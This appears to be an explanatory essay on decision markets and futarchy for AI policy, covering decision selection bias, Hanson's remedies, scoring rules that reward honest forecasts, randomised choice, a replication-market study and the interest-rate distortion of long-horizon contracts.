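Before the reveal, A is slightly more likely to land heads, yet a contract on B is worth much more. Suppose a trader buys one at a price of M. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1 after the reveal, the organizer will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price should collapse. Let q be the chance that the organizer then voids B's market, in which case the trader gets M back. Otherwise, the organizer flips B anyway and the contract pays nothing. The trader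 breaks even when

M = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × q × M,

which gives

M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

If q is zero, M is $0.59, which matches the true chance of heads. If q is 0.5, M is $0.74. If q is 1, M is $1, because the trader either wins or gets a refund.

The price of B on Manifold rose to about $0.90, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the platform's newsletter. By the formula, that price implies that traders put q at 84%. Hanson models the same test but assumes that the organizer is equally likely to flip the worse coin whichever kind B is. On that assumption, the same price implies a mistake about 14% of the time.

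Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the price, but the large difference between the coins remained. Traders had no obvious way to profit from closing it, because $0.90 was a reasonable price for a contract with those refund rules. B turned out to be an always-heads coin, but the chance of that was 59% before the reveal, so the result does not show that the price was a good estimate at the time.

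The procedure is a good way to choose a coin. If traders respond correctly to the reveal, the organizer flips B if B always lands heads and A if B always lands tails. The chance of heads is then 59% + 41% × 60%, or about 84%, compared with 60% for someone who flips A without waiting for the reveal. The early price misleads only someone who takes it for B's chance of landing heads.

Dynomight therefore proposed a variant in which the price can still be wrong when the decision comes. B's nature starts out secret, and each day the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organizer closes trading and flips the higher-priced coin. If it is 2, the organizer reveals B's nature. Otherwise, trading continues the next day. The decision and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so q is 0.5 and B is worth $0.74. If the decision comes first, the organizer flips B, even though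 A is the better choice.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be far larger. If B had a 43% chance of being an always-heads coin, the same calculation would put its price slightly above $0.60, and the organizer would still choose it over A.

### How artificial is the test?

The Manifold article compares the coin test to gerrymandering. A party with 40% of the vote can win six of ten seats by drawing district boundaries in its favor, but few people conclude from this that elections are fundamentally flawed. It also points out that the test relies on artificial conditions: traders know the exact odds, the organizer reveals the answer before the market closes, and the prices alone determine the decision.

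These objections do little to support a market on AI policy. B is overpriced because traders will probably get a refund, and they can count on refunds without knowing the exact odds, which just make the error easy to measure. Nobody has promised to reveal how dangerous AI is, but years of test results and accidents may provide evidence between today's trading and a decision on a treaty. Leaving the decision to officials rather than to prices can make the error larger, because the officials may know things that traders don't.

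The article also describes an experiment in which Manifold's traders used futarchy to play rock-paper-scissors against a player called Tumbles, who fixed each move before trading opened. Each of the traders' three possible moves had its own market. The traders played the move with the highest price, and its contract paid out if they went on to win the best-of-seven match. The organizer voided the other two markets. The traders won 4–3, but someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, and the article does not treat the result as a meaningful test.

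### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson agrees that both versions of the coin test produce badly biased prices. He calls the problem decision selection bias. He discussed it in a talk in October 1999, long before the coin test, and his slides from 2002 list it among the potential problems of conditional markets.

According to Hanson, the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and someone then makes a decision that depends on that information. If nothing new can come out between the price and the decision, the decision can't reveal anything that the price left out.

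Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives a fuller account, using a company whose board must keep or dismiss its chief executive. In a simplified version with invented numbers, dismissal would certainly leave the share price at $100, while keeping the executive would lead to $130 or $60 with equal probability, for an average of $95. Traders don't know which it will be, but the board does, so it keeps the executive only in the $130 case. Traders therefore pay $130 for a share conditional on keeping the executive and $100 conditional on dismissal. An outsider would think from these prices that the board should keep the executive, although dismissal is better on average given what the traders know.

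Hanson designed the original example as a worst case. After trying other correlations between the two possible share prices, he concludes that the problem is "rare overall". That conclusion may hold for a varied mix of company decisions. It is less likely to hold for laws and treaties on AI, since governments are especially likely to adopt them in response to news about danger.

### Applying the remedies to AI policy

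Hanson's first remedy is to let people with inside information trade, or to publish what the decision-makers know. This seems most practical for a decision within one company. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model, for example, could let staff who had seen the test results trade until the decision. For a treaty, negotiators and intelligence officials in several countries would have to do the same, and many of them could not legally reveal what they know. Insiders may also want to mislead. In the rock-paper-scissors match, Tumbles could bet until twelve hours before each round ended, despite being the opponent. Even honest insiders can reveal only what they already know, so their trades cannot reflect a discovery made next year.

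Announcing clearly when the decision will be made deals with later discoveries, because traders who know that a vote is about to happen needn't worry that lawmakers will learn something new before it. Hanson suggests measuring the price over a short, known period and paying more for information just beforehand, so that news comes out before the measurement begins. In the treaty example, prices just before the decision, after the danger had become plain, would show the treaty's true effect in those circumstances, which is to cut the risk from 40% to 20%.

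A price from the last hour before a treaty vote comes too late to help a campaigner decide today whether to spend five years working for the treaty. Treaties also rarely have one moment of decision, since governments negotiate, sign and ratify them over years.

For cases where nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would add an option to decide later. In the second coin test, a new set of markets on flipping A, flipping B, and waiting would open just before each possible decision. The same approach could turn the treaty question into a series of choices. With the invented numbers from the treaty example, signing the treaty now gives a risk of 5.6%, and ruling it out forever gives 11.2%. Waiting, and then signing as often as governments do in the example, gives 8.1%. Correct prices for these options would favor signing now, whereas the original pair of contracts made the treaty look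 harmful.

For this to work, governments would have to make a real choice at each date, and organizers would need new markets each time. Traders in the "wait" market would also have to predict how well governments will decide in the future. That is part of what the two camps disagree about, but it is at least a relevant part.

Random decisions remove the bias most completely, because a random choice gives no evidence about AI. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* describes one way to use them. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which says to judge an action by what it would be evidence for.) With a probability of 99.9%, the organizer voids every bet and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices as advice. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the decision-maker picks an option at random and the bets stand. Traders can win or lose only when the choice is random, so they have reason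 to predict the option's effect, provided that the payments are large enough to make up for how rarely the bets stand.

Critics of the plan asked why anyone would study a market that almost never pays out. The post's answer is that an organizer who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders could instead offer $10 million, payable only if the bets stand. Insuring against that one-in-a-thousand event would cost about $10,010. The organizer could also run a thousand markets and announce that the bets will stand in only one, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. One commenter doubted that this would be enough, since the traders' money could earn about 5% a year in safe investments.

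Hanson suggests adopting policies as usual but rejecting at random about 5% of those that would have passed. A reader's comment on *Decision Selection Bias* identifies a gap in this plan. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, rejects 60 on their merits, and draws lots to reject 2 of the other 40. A contract that pays whenever a proposal is rejected will still mostly reflect the 60 rejected on their merits. To measure the effect of rejection, traders would need a separate contract that counts only the random rejections.

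Randomization is impractical for the largest AI decisions. Governments are unlikely to choose at random whether to halt AI development, and one country cannot commit the others to accept the result. A commenter on the 99.9% plan raises the same problem on a smaller scale, noting that someone worried about a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple choose at random whether to sue. Random choice is more realistic for small measures. A regulator could draw lots to decide which developers must accept outside audits this year, while traders bet on how many safety incidents the audited and unaudited groups will have. The result could help settle a dispute about audits, but it would provide little direct evidence about the risk of extinction.

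Another remedy is to identify the confounder and adjust for it. This requires no control over governments, but Anders_H rejected it as impractical. In the treaty example, traders would price catastrophe with and without a treaty, both if the danger becomes plain and if it doesn't. They would also price the chance that the danger becomes plain. Anyone could then calculate the risk with a treaty as 20% × 20% + 80% × 2% = 5.6%.

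Anders_H objected that the number of markets grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, and each needs one market with the policy and one without. A commenter with expertise in the field replied that far fewer may be enough if most of the possible causes don't influence one another. People must also agree in advance on what the confounders are. For AI, the main one is how dangerous the systems turn out to be, and the two camps may never agree on what counts as plain danger. Still, for a treaty this adjustment looks more feasible than rolling dice, and a survey would need only a few extra questions to make it.

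### Can a market create its own bias?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that Hanson's remedies fail even when nobody outside the market has any say. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve the statue, they will expect welfare to be high if it is approved, and bid up the contract conditional on approval. The higher price leads to approval, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which people coordinate on a signal with no importance of its own.

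Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad times are equally likely and that welfare is 150 in good times and 100 in bad. If the market approves the bull 60% of the time when times are good and 40% when they are bad, the probability of good times is 60% given approval and 40% given rejection. If the bull itself has no effect, expected welfare is therefore 130 given approval and 120 given rejection. The market would approve a bull that reduced welfare by 5 points, because the contract for approval would be worth 125, still more than the 120 for rejection.

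The same reasoning could make a market reject a useful policy. In the post's example, traders may take a bailout before an economic crisis as confirmation that a crisis is coming. Similarly, if traders see the adoption of a treaty to pause AI as a sign that the danger is serious, they may price the treaty as harmful and prevent its adoption, even when it would help.

The weak point is the 60% and 40%, because the model simply assumes that approval is more likely in good times. If prices alone determine the decision, anything that influences it must do so through the prices. Traders who can see the final prices already know which option will win, so they learn nothing about the economy when it does. Hanson uses this argument to support making the moment of decision clear. The post replies that traders have to bet before they know the final prices, and that other traders may know things they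 don't. The disagreement is therefore about how much private information stays out of the price until the last moment. Running an ordinary market on the economy at the same time should reveal much of that information. Hanson says theory is of limited help here and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

The post is more convincing when it criticizes small amounts of randomization. If a coin flip replaces the market's decision 5% of the time but the contracts pay in every case, the false signal shrinks by only 5%. Contracts that pay only when a coin flip determines the decision avoid this problem. Officials don't influence the decision in those cases, so the post's claim that traders would still price in how officials use the market's advice doesn't follow.

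The post also objects that such contracts make it cheap to influence decisions. Suppose the bets stand 1% of the time, and in the other 99% officials follow the higher price four times out of five. A contractor who wants a government job could then risk almost 160 times the job's value on pushing up its own price and still expect to gain, because a bet on either of the two options stands only once in 200 times. Defenders of randomization reply that other traders could make equally large bets against the contractor. The post argues that those traders would have to tie up just as much money without the prospect of a government job to make it worthwhile.

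There is little real evidence on either side. The post cites markets that Ford ran for its employees in the mid-2000s, which forecast how much customers would like a new car feature if market researchers tested it. Contracts at low and middling prices were priced far too high. Traders may have reasoned that a feature had some merit if managers chose to test it, which would be decision selection bias. But the economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz, whose study the post quotes, also learned from Ford that researchers had not shown some of the features to customers, and that the company may have refunded those bets rather than counting them as losses. In that case, some of the apparent overpricing comes from treating voided contracts as worthless.

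### A survey that fixes the danger first

Survey questions can have the same ambiguity. Respondents could read "What is the risk if companies adopt safeguards?" as a question about what adoption would reveal about the risk or about how adoption would change it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters using questions of this kind. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. A memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives the experts' median answers.

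| Situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The virology question works as a crux. An AI system that passes the test probably has other dangerous skills too, so troubleshooting ability is not the only reason for the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Someone who wants to know how worried to be after hearing the result doesn't need to separate these causes. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists by April 2025. Experts who stand by their conditional forecasts should therefore have already moved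 most of the way to 1.5%.

The survey's policy question, which is about safeguards, avoids the worst of the problem. According to the institute, experts were asked to assume that AI had given non-experts this ability, and then to estimate how protective measures would change the risk. The measures were safeguards against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a legal duty on companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. Because the experts took the dangerous ability as given, they had less reason to treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become dangerous. Their estimates fell by about two thirds, which suggests that most of them were thinking about what the measures would do.

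But the description does not say why the measures are in place. One expert might imagine that governments acted after a failed attack, which would mean that capable attackers exist. Another might imagine unusually competent governments, which would also be good at stopping outbreaks. The first assumption makes the safeguards look less effective than they are, and the second makes them look more effective. The study's abstract cautiously describes the 0.4% as a forecast "conditional on the adoption" of the measures, while the memo says that respondents believe the measures could substantially reduce the risk. The answers support the memo's reading only as a rough estimate.

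A later project by the institute separates the two kinds of question more clearly. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial by Active Site, which randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models. Random assignment lets the trial measure the effect of AI access on the novices' performance. Separately, forecasters said in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. The trial's result does not itself cause or prevent an epidemic, so the ordinary conditional probability is the right one to ask for here.

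One more sentence could have made the safeguards question clearer. For example, it could have asked experts to suppose that a law requiring the measures takes effect on a given date for reasons unrelated to any attack or to the quality of the government. A survey can stipulate this, but traders in a market are paid according to what happens after a real law passes, so they will consider why that law might pass.

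## How to reward forecasts about options that are not chosen

A decision market collects forecasts about every option, but only the chosen option produces a result to check them against. Traders whose forecasts influence the choice therefore also influence which of their forecasts are scored, and they can sometimes earn more by lying. This problem can arise even without the late news that leads to decision selection bias.

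### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they reported and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters can't expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying everyone $5 whatever they say is proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate. Designers therefore want a strictly proper rule, under which forecasters expect to earn less if they misreport.

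The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast as the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance expects a score of −0.500 for reporting 80%, −0.545 for reporting 90% and −0.526 for reporting 70%.

Hanson extended such rules to groups. The market shows one public forecast, which anyone may replace, and pays each trader the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel out across these payments, so the organizer's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of traders. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula, can run the same scheme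 through ordinary buying and selling.

### A profitable lie

Suppose an AI developer can add one of two safeguards, A or B, to a model. A market for each gives the probability that it will work if the developer adds it. The prices are 50% for A and 70% for B. The developer will choose the safeguard with the higher final price and void the other market. The last trader believes the true chances are 80% for A and 85% for B.

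| Trader's report | Developer chooses | Forecast that counts | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for A, 85% for B | B | B, raised from 70% to 85% | 0.061 |
| 80% for A, 79% for B | A | A, raised from 50% to 80% | 0.193 |

The payments come from the logarithmic rule:

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.70) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) = 0.061

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.50) = 0.193

The trader can correct a larger error in A's price than in B's, so the trader wants the developer to choose A. Understating B by six points leads the developer to choose A, and the trader loses no money on B because the developer then voids B's market. The developer ends up with the worse safeguard. The trader has no stake in either safeguard, unlike a manipulator who buys shares to move a price for an outside reason.

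Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 for the case of a single expert. Chen and colleagues give a harsher example, in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports honestly, the company will choose wind and the expert will earn nothing, because the report didn't change the forecast for wind. The expert does better by claiming that wind is hopeless. The company then invests in solar, and the expert collects a reward for predicting that solar would probably fail.

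If the market stayed open, another trader could correct the false price. In the safeguards example, a trader who also believed 85% was right for B would expect to earn 0.012 by moving its price back up from 79%. The developer would then choose B, and the liar would expect to earn 0.049 instead of the 0.061 expected from an honest forecast. That loss is small compared with the possible gain, so lying still has the higher expected return unless the chance of a correction is above about 92%.

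### Every option needs a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a payment formula can make honesty strictly the best strategy if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices are.

To see why, suppose that a third safeguard, C, has no chance of being chosen. Two forecasters who agree about A and B but disagree about C would expect the same payment from any given report, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. Reporting their own beliefs therefore can't be the single best choice for both.

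If every option does have a chance, the organizer can draw lots and divide each score by the probability of the option drawn. That probability then cancels out of the expected payment:

chance of selection × (score / chance of selection) = score

Traders therefore expect to earn as much as they would if the organizer could try every option and score every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare the organizer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be picked, students have reason to work equally hard on all of them.

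Suppose that the developer now picks the safeguard with the higher price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Scores for the 5% option are multiplied by 20. An honest trader in the earlier example faces these payments:

| What happens | Chance, by the trader's beliefs | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer draws B, and it works | 80.75% | +0.20 |
| Developer draws B, and it fails | 14.25% | −0.73 |
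| Developer draws A, and it works | 4% | +9.40 |
| Developer draws A, and it fails | 1% | −18.33 |

On average the trader earns 0.061 for improving B's forecast and 0.193 for improving A's, a total of 0.254. Reporting 79% for B would still earn 0.193 from A but only 0.049 from B, so the lie that used to triple the expected payment now lowers it by 0.012.

Traders don't need to know the exact chances in advance. The organizer can set them after seeing the final forecasts, as long as traders trust that none will be zero. If officials also consider late news when setting the chances, and state them truthfully, the same division removes decision selection bias.

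The theorem applies to each forecast separately, so it doesn't guarantee full honesty. Someone who can trade several times may still mislead other traders first and profit later by correcting them, as in an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether the market will gather everything traders know when information about one option is relevant to another. This is usually the case in AI policy, because evidence about how dangerous the systems are affects the forecast for every option.

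### What the lottery costs

The most obvious drawback is that the organizer must sometimes take an option that the market rates as worse. This hardly matters when the options are nearly equal. Choosing A over B in 5% of cases lowers the chance of a working safeguard by a quarter of a percentage point on average. If A had only a 5% chance of working, the reduction from the same lottery would be four points.

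Payments also become large and volatile. If one unit of score is worth $100, the honest trader in the last table expects to earn $25 but has a 1% chance of losing $1,833. The theorem assumes traders care only about average winnings, but many people would refuse such a bet or insist on a much smaller one.

The organizer faces a similar risk. In an ordinary market that opens at 50%, the organizer pays at most ln 2, or about $69 at the same scale, even if traders become certain and are right. The maximum rises to $1,386 for an option with a 5% chance of selection and $6,931 for one with a 1% chance, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. An organizer who can afford to lose $2,000 must give each option at least a 3.5% chance. For organizers who want the best result on average, Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the preferred option as often as the budget allows.

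*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes selling shares in a way that shifts most of the traders' risk to the organizer. If the organizer chooses an option and it succeeds, each share in its success pays $1 divided by the option's chance of selection. Otherwise the share pays nothing, and there are no refunds. If an option has a 5% chance of selection, a winning share pays $20. Someone who thinks the option has an 80% chance of success if chosen values the share at 5% × 80% × $20 = 80 cents, so observers can still read the price as a probability. Someone who buys a share for 50 cents will probably lose the 50 cents but can't lose more.

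In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, a trader moves the forecast for one option from 50% to 88% and for another from 50% to 27%. If the first option has a 5% chance of being chosen, the largest possible losses, in units of score, are as follows.

| | Payment by score | Payment by shares |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| Organizer | 11.3 | 37.9 |

With shares, the organizer can't know the largest possible loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares in an option that then wins the draw. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using outside insurers. If an option has a 5% chance of being drawn, a pair of its shares, one on success and one on failure, costs $1 and pays $20 if the option is drawn, whether it then succeeds or fails. An insurer can therefore sell such pairs and take on risk from the lottery without needing an opinion about the option, and the sales don't move the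 forecast. Insurers will charge for taking on this risk.

### Two ways to avoid the lottery

An organizer who has other evidence to score forecasts against does not need to wait for the result of the chosen option. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose asking traders to predict a private signal that the organizer already has. The organizer can score forecasts against this signal whichever option is chosen, so traders gain nothing by lying to influence the decision, and the organizer can always choose the option that looks best.

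For example, the developer might run a small secret trial of a safeguard. Suppose that, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the trial gives a good result two times in three if the safeguard would work and one time in three if it would not. A trader who thinks A has an 80% chance of working should give a good result a probability of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%. If the trader thinks B has an 85% chance, the same calculation gives 61.7%. The developer can convert these forecasts back into 80% and 85% and choose B.

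The conversion works only if the developer knows how reliable the trial is and the trial's errors are independent of the traders' errors. If both rely on the same flawed test, traders earn money by predicting its result, and the developer may choose a safeguard that passes tests but doesn't work.

An organizer without a signal could get one from an adviser who receives a share of the eventual profit, or from two people whose reports the organizer compares. In either case, the people who supply the signal must not collude with those who predict it. In simulations of the basic version, self-interested learning programs performed nearly as well as a calculation that used all their information. Collusion may be harder to prevent among human experts with friends and interests in the field.

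The other approach is to ask for a recommendation and follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer concluded in *Decision Scoring Rules* that an organizer who does this can pay an expert to reveal the best option and its expected value to the organizer, but nothing more about its likely results. If the organizer also rewards the expert for predicting those results in detail, the expert has a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict, even an option that is certain to fail, over a promising one with uncertain results.

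The payment method that works amounts to selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the project's result is scored from 0 to 100 points and each share pays $1 per point. The organizer offers the first share at $1, the next at $2, and so on up to $100. An expert who expects 70 points will buy the shares priced below $70, which reveals the estimate. An expert who owns shares also wants the organizer to choose the best option. If there are several experts, the organizer must forbid them to bet against the project, because anyone who did would gain if it went badly.

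These schemes may help an organizer make a good decision, but they would do little to settle an argument about AI risk. An expert who recommends a policy has no strict incentive to reveal how much worse the alternatives are. If the possible outcomes range from great benefit to catastrophe, the expert also has no strict incentive to reveal the probability of catastrophe, because the payment depends only on the average outcome. A concerned expert and a skeptical one could recommend the same policy and still disagree about the risk.

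### A decision market for repeating experiments

A field project tested the lottery design by using a market to decide which published experiments to repeat. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which began with 41 social science experiments published in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018. The original researchers had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Chen and Pfeiffer, whose theory the market put into practice, were among the paper's 22 authors.

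In November 2021, 162 researchers, all with doctorates or working toward one, traded for two weeks on whether the main results of 41 experiments would hold up. Each received tokens worth $50, and together they made 4,412 trades. They knew that the team would repeat only the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. A correct share paid one token if the experiment was among the 24 with the highest or lowest prices, 17/2 = 8.5 tokens if it was one of the 2 random picks, and nothing if it was not repeated. Because each of the 17 middle experiments had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked, a correct share in one was also worth one token on average.

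The team counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original study. The new samples were on average 3.5 times as large as the original ones.

| Group | Average final price | Successful repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 86.6% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 random picks | | 0 of 2 |

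The prices were useful, but the sample is small. The difference between the top and bottom groups has a p-value of 0.036, which Holzmeister and colleagues call only suggestive because they had set a threshold of 0.005 in advance. Which group did better also depends on how success is defined. Under another test, a study passes if the new effect does not differ significantly from the original one, and 9 of the bottom 12 passed compared with only 6 of the top 12. Small, imprecise original studies pass this test more easily, and traders had not been asked to predict its results.

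A survey did nearly as well as the market. Before trading, the same researchers had estimated each experiment's chance of success, without being paid for accuracy. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the results, compared with 0.51 for the market prices. The market's average error was smaller, at 35 percentage points against 42, but the difference in squared error was not statistically significant. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that simple polls, which cost less, may be a practical alternative.

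The project shows that an organizer can run the lottery and that traders will take part. It had no comparison market without the larger payments, so it can't show whether they made anyone more honest. It also avoided the hardest feature of policy decisions, which is that adopting a law is supposed to change what happens. Repeating an experiment reveals whether its result holds up but doesn't change the answer.

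### Which AI decisions could include a lottery?

The closest match in AI is the choice of which evaluations to run on a new model. Suppose a developer has 40 possible tests and time for 12. Traders could bet on whether each test would find a dangerous ability. The developer would run the 10 tests with the highest prices and draw 2 at random from the other 30, with shares in those 2 paying 15 times as much. At worst, the draw would waste some time on an uninformative test, and traders would learn the results within weeks. The developer could also reserve places for tests on which the concerned and skeptical camps make very different predictions, since those results are the most likely to bring the camps closer together.

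A lottery would also suit small research grants. A funder could support the 20 proposals with the highest prices and 3 others drawn at random, then pay traders according to an outside panel's verdict two years later. Over hundreds of such grants, the occasional large payout should average out. A regulator could select most audit targets by price and the rest at random, which would also mean that no company could be sure of escaping an audit. In all these cases, a bad draw does little harm and the organizer can repeat the process many times.

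The decision whether to pause a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its time, is a much worse candidate for random choice. Suppose traders put the risk of a serious accident at 10% if the developer releases the model and 2% if it pauses. To give traders a reason to forecast honestly about both options, the developer might promise to decide by a random draw, with a 99% chance of pausing and a 1% chance of release. Compared with always pausing, this would add only 0.08 percentage points to the average risk. But if the draw came up "release", the developer would have to release a model that traders had just rated five times as dangerous as the alternative. Its managers would probably refuse, and regulators might stop them if they did not. Traders who foresee this will treat the chance of release as zero and lose their incentive to forecast its risk honestly. Chen and colleagues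 warn that a promise to take a bad option may not be credible.

National laws have the same weakness, because a legislature that dislikes the result of a draw can vote again. With a treaty, no country can commit the others to the result, and there would be only one draw, so the payments could not average out. A legislature could more plausibly pass a law that applies to all companies and draw lots, as with audits, to decide which must comply first.

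## Questions that pay out too late or never

A lottery can give every option a chance of being tested, but traders also need to collect their winnings while money is still useful to them. A conditional market on AI risk may not allow this, for three reasons. The condition may never come true, in which case the organizer voids the market and the trader has lent money without earning anything. The answer may come decades later, when the same money would have grown many times over elsewhere. Or the answer may come when money has no value to the winner, as with human extinction. Better terms can compensate traders for an unmet condition or a long wait, but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

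### Prices that nobody corrects

Suppose a trader pays m for a $1 contract on Y, conditional on X. The trader gives X a probability of c, and gives Y a probability of p if X happens. The expected gain per dollar staked is

c × (p/m − 1).

A bet against Y costs 1 − m, so its expected gain per dollar is c × ((1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1).

Let c be 10% and p be 30%, and suppose the exchange holds the money for four years whatever happens. At 4% a year, a dollar in a savings account would grow to about $1.17 in that time. The bet must therefore earn more than 17 cents per dollar to be worth making:

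0.1 × (0.3/m − 1) > 0.17, so m < 0.3/2.7 = 11%

0.1 × (0.7/(1 − m) − 1) > 0.17, so m > 1 − 0.7/2.7 = 74%

A trader who is sure that 30% is the right price will leave any price between 11% and 74% alone.

Two such traders would not even bet against each other. If one is certain Y will follow X, the other is certain it won't, and each stakes 50 cents, then each expects to win 5 cents on average (a 10% chance of 50 cents) but gives up 8.5 cents of interest. In general, both sides can expect to gain only if their probabilities for Y differ by more than the interest lost per dollar staked, divided by c. Here they would have to differ by more than 170 percentage points, which is impossible. Any price in such a market comes from people who trade for fun or from an organizer's subsidy.

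The table shows how the range changes with the terms, for a trader who believes 30%.

| Four-year market | Buying pays below | Betting against pays above | Disagreement needed for a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% condition, no interest | 11% | 74% | 170 points |
| The same, but X is decided after one year | 20% | 54% | 53 points |
| The same as the first, but the exchange pays 3.5% | 25% | 43% | 22 points |
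| No condition, no interest | 26% | 40% | 17 points |

A concerned trader at 20% and a skeptic near zero would bet against each other only in the last of these markets. Judging by the second row, an early deadline for the condition would be an easy improvement, because most traders would get their money back quickly. An exchange can also let traders stake the same dollar on conditions that exclude each other, such as "treaty" and "no treaty", because only one of the bets will stand.

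No such adjustment works for a contract that pays in January 2100. At 4% a year, a dollar grows to about $17.50 by then, so a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth less than 6 cents today. Even if the contract were unconditional, the trader who puts the probability at 30% would buy it only at a price below 1.7% and bet against it only at a price above 96%.

### What the delay does to real prices

On Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, traders could bet in 2025 on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, report that the contract against it traded at around 96 cents for months. That price more likely reflects the return of about 4% that traders wanted for tying up their money for most of a year than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Prices can be even further from the true probabilities when traders have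 other uses for their money. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, Polymarket prices implied a 6.5% chance of the Democrats winning Kentucky as late as June of an election year, when the true figure was more like 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep cash free for other bets.

Gebele and Matthes treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. They estimated the discount from contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never sharply reversed. Near-certain contracts tended to be cheaper when payment was further away, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that tendency. Some of the contracts used for the estimate were probably not quite certain, and they acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes the estimated discount too large.

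The distortion pushes prices toward 50%, because when a contract costs 5 cents, a bet on the event ties up 5 cents and a bet against it ties up 95 cents. This is a particular problem for AI risk. If traders leave a price of 4% alone even when they are sure the event won't happen, it is hard to tell a risk of 0.12% from one of 3% by looking at the market price.

Several exchanges now pay interest on stakes. As of December 2026, Kalshi, a US exchange, pays a variable 3.5% on cash and open positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. ForecastEx contracts paid 3.13% in July, according to Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets*. Polymarket offers 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026 it listed 13, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI.

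The best evidence on whether interest helps comes from a simulation. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) had AI language models trade on events whose true probability the experimenter knew, with a wait of either four days or two years. The longer wait cut the share of wealth the models invested from 75% to 17%, and interest raised it to 62%. The longer wait also added only 0.72 percentage points of error, of which interest removed about 83%. Maresca compares the added error with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in 2013 in trades on the exchange Intrade.

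Real markets may do worse because distant events are harder to predict. Maresca gave the models the same information for both waiting periods. Language models may also trade more rationally than people. Nobody could yet check the result against real long-term markets, because Kalshi began paying interest only in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025.

Maresca also points out two limits of the policy. Exchanges pay interest on the current value of a position, so someone who buys at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 earns half as much interest while waiting to be proved right. Many traders also expect to earn more from other investments than from a savings account. If a trader expects 7% a year from stocks, an exchange that pays 3.5% leaves the range in the earlier example at 11% to 73%, almost as wide as with no interest. An exchange could fix this by holding traders' stakes in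 a stock fund.

### A dollar after the end of the world

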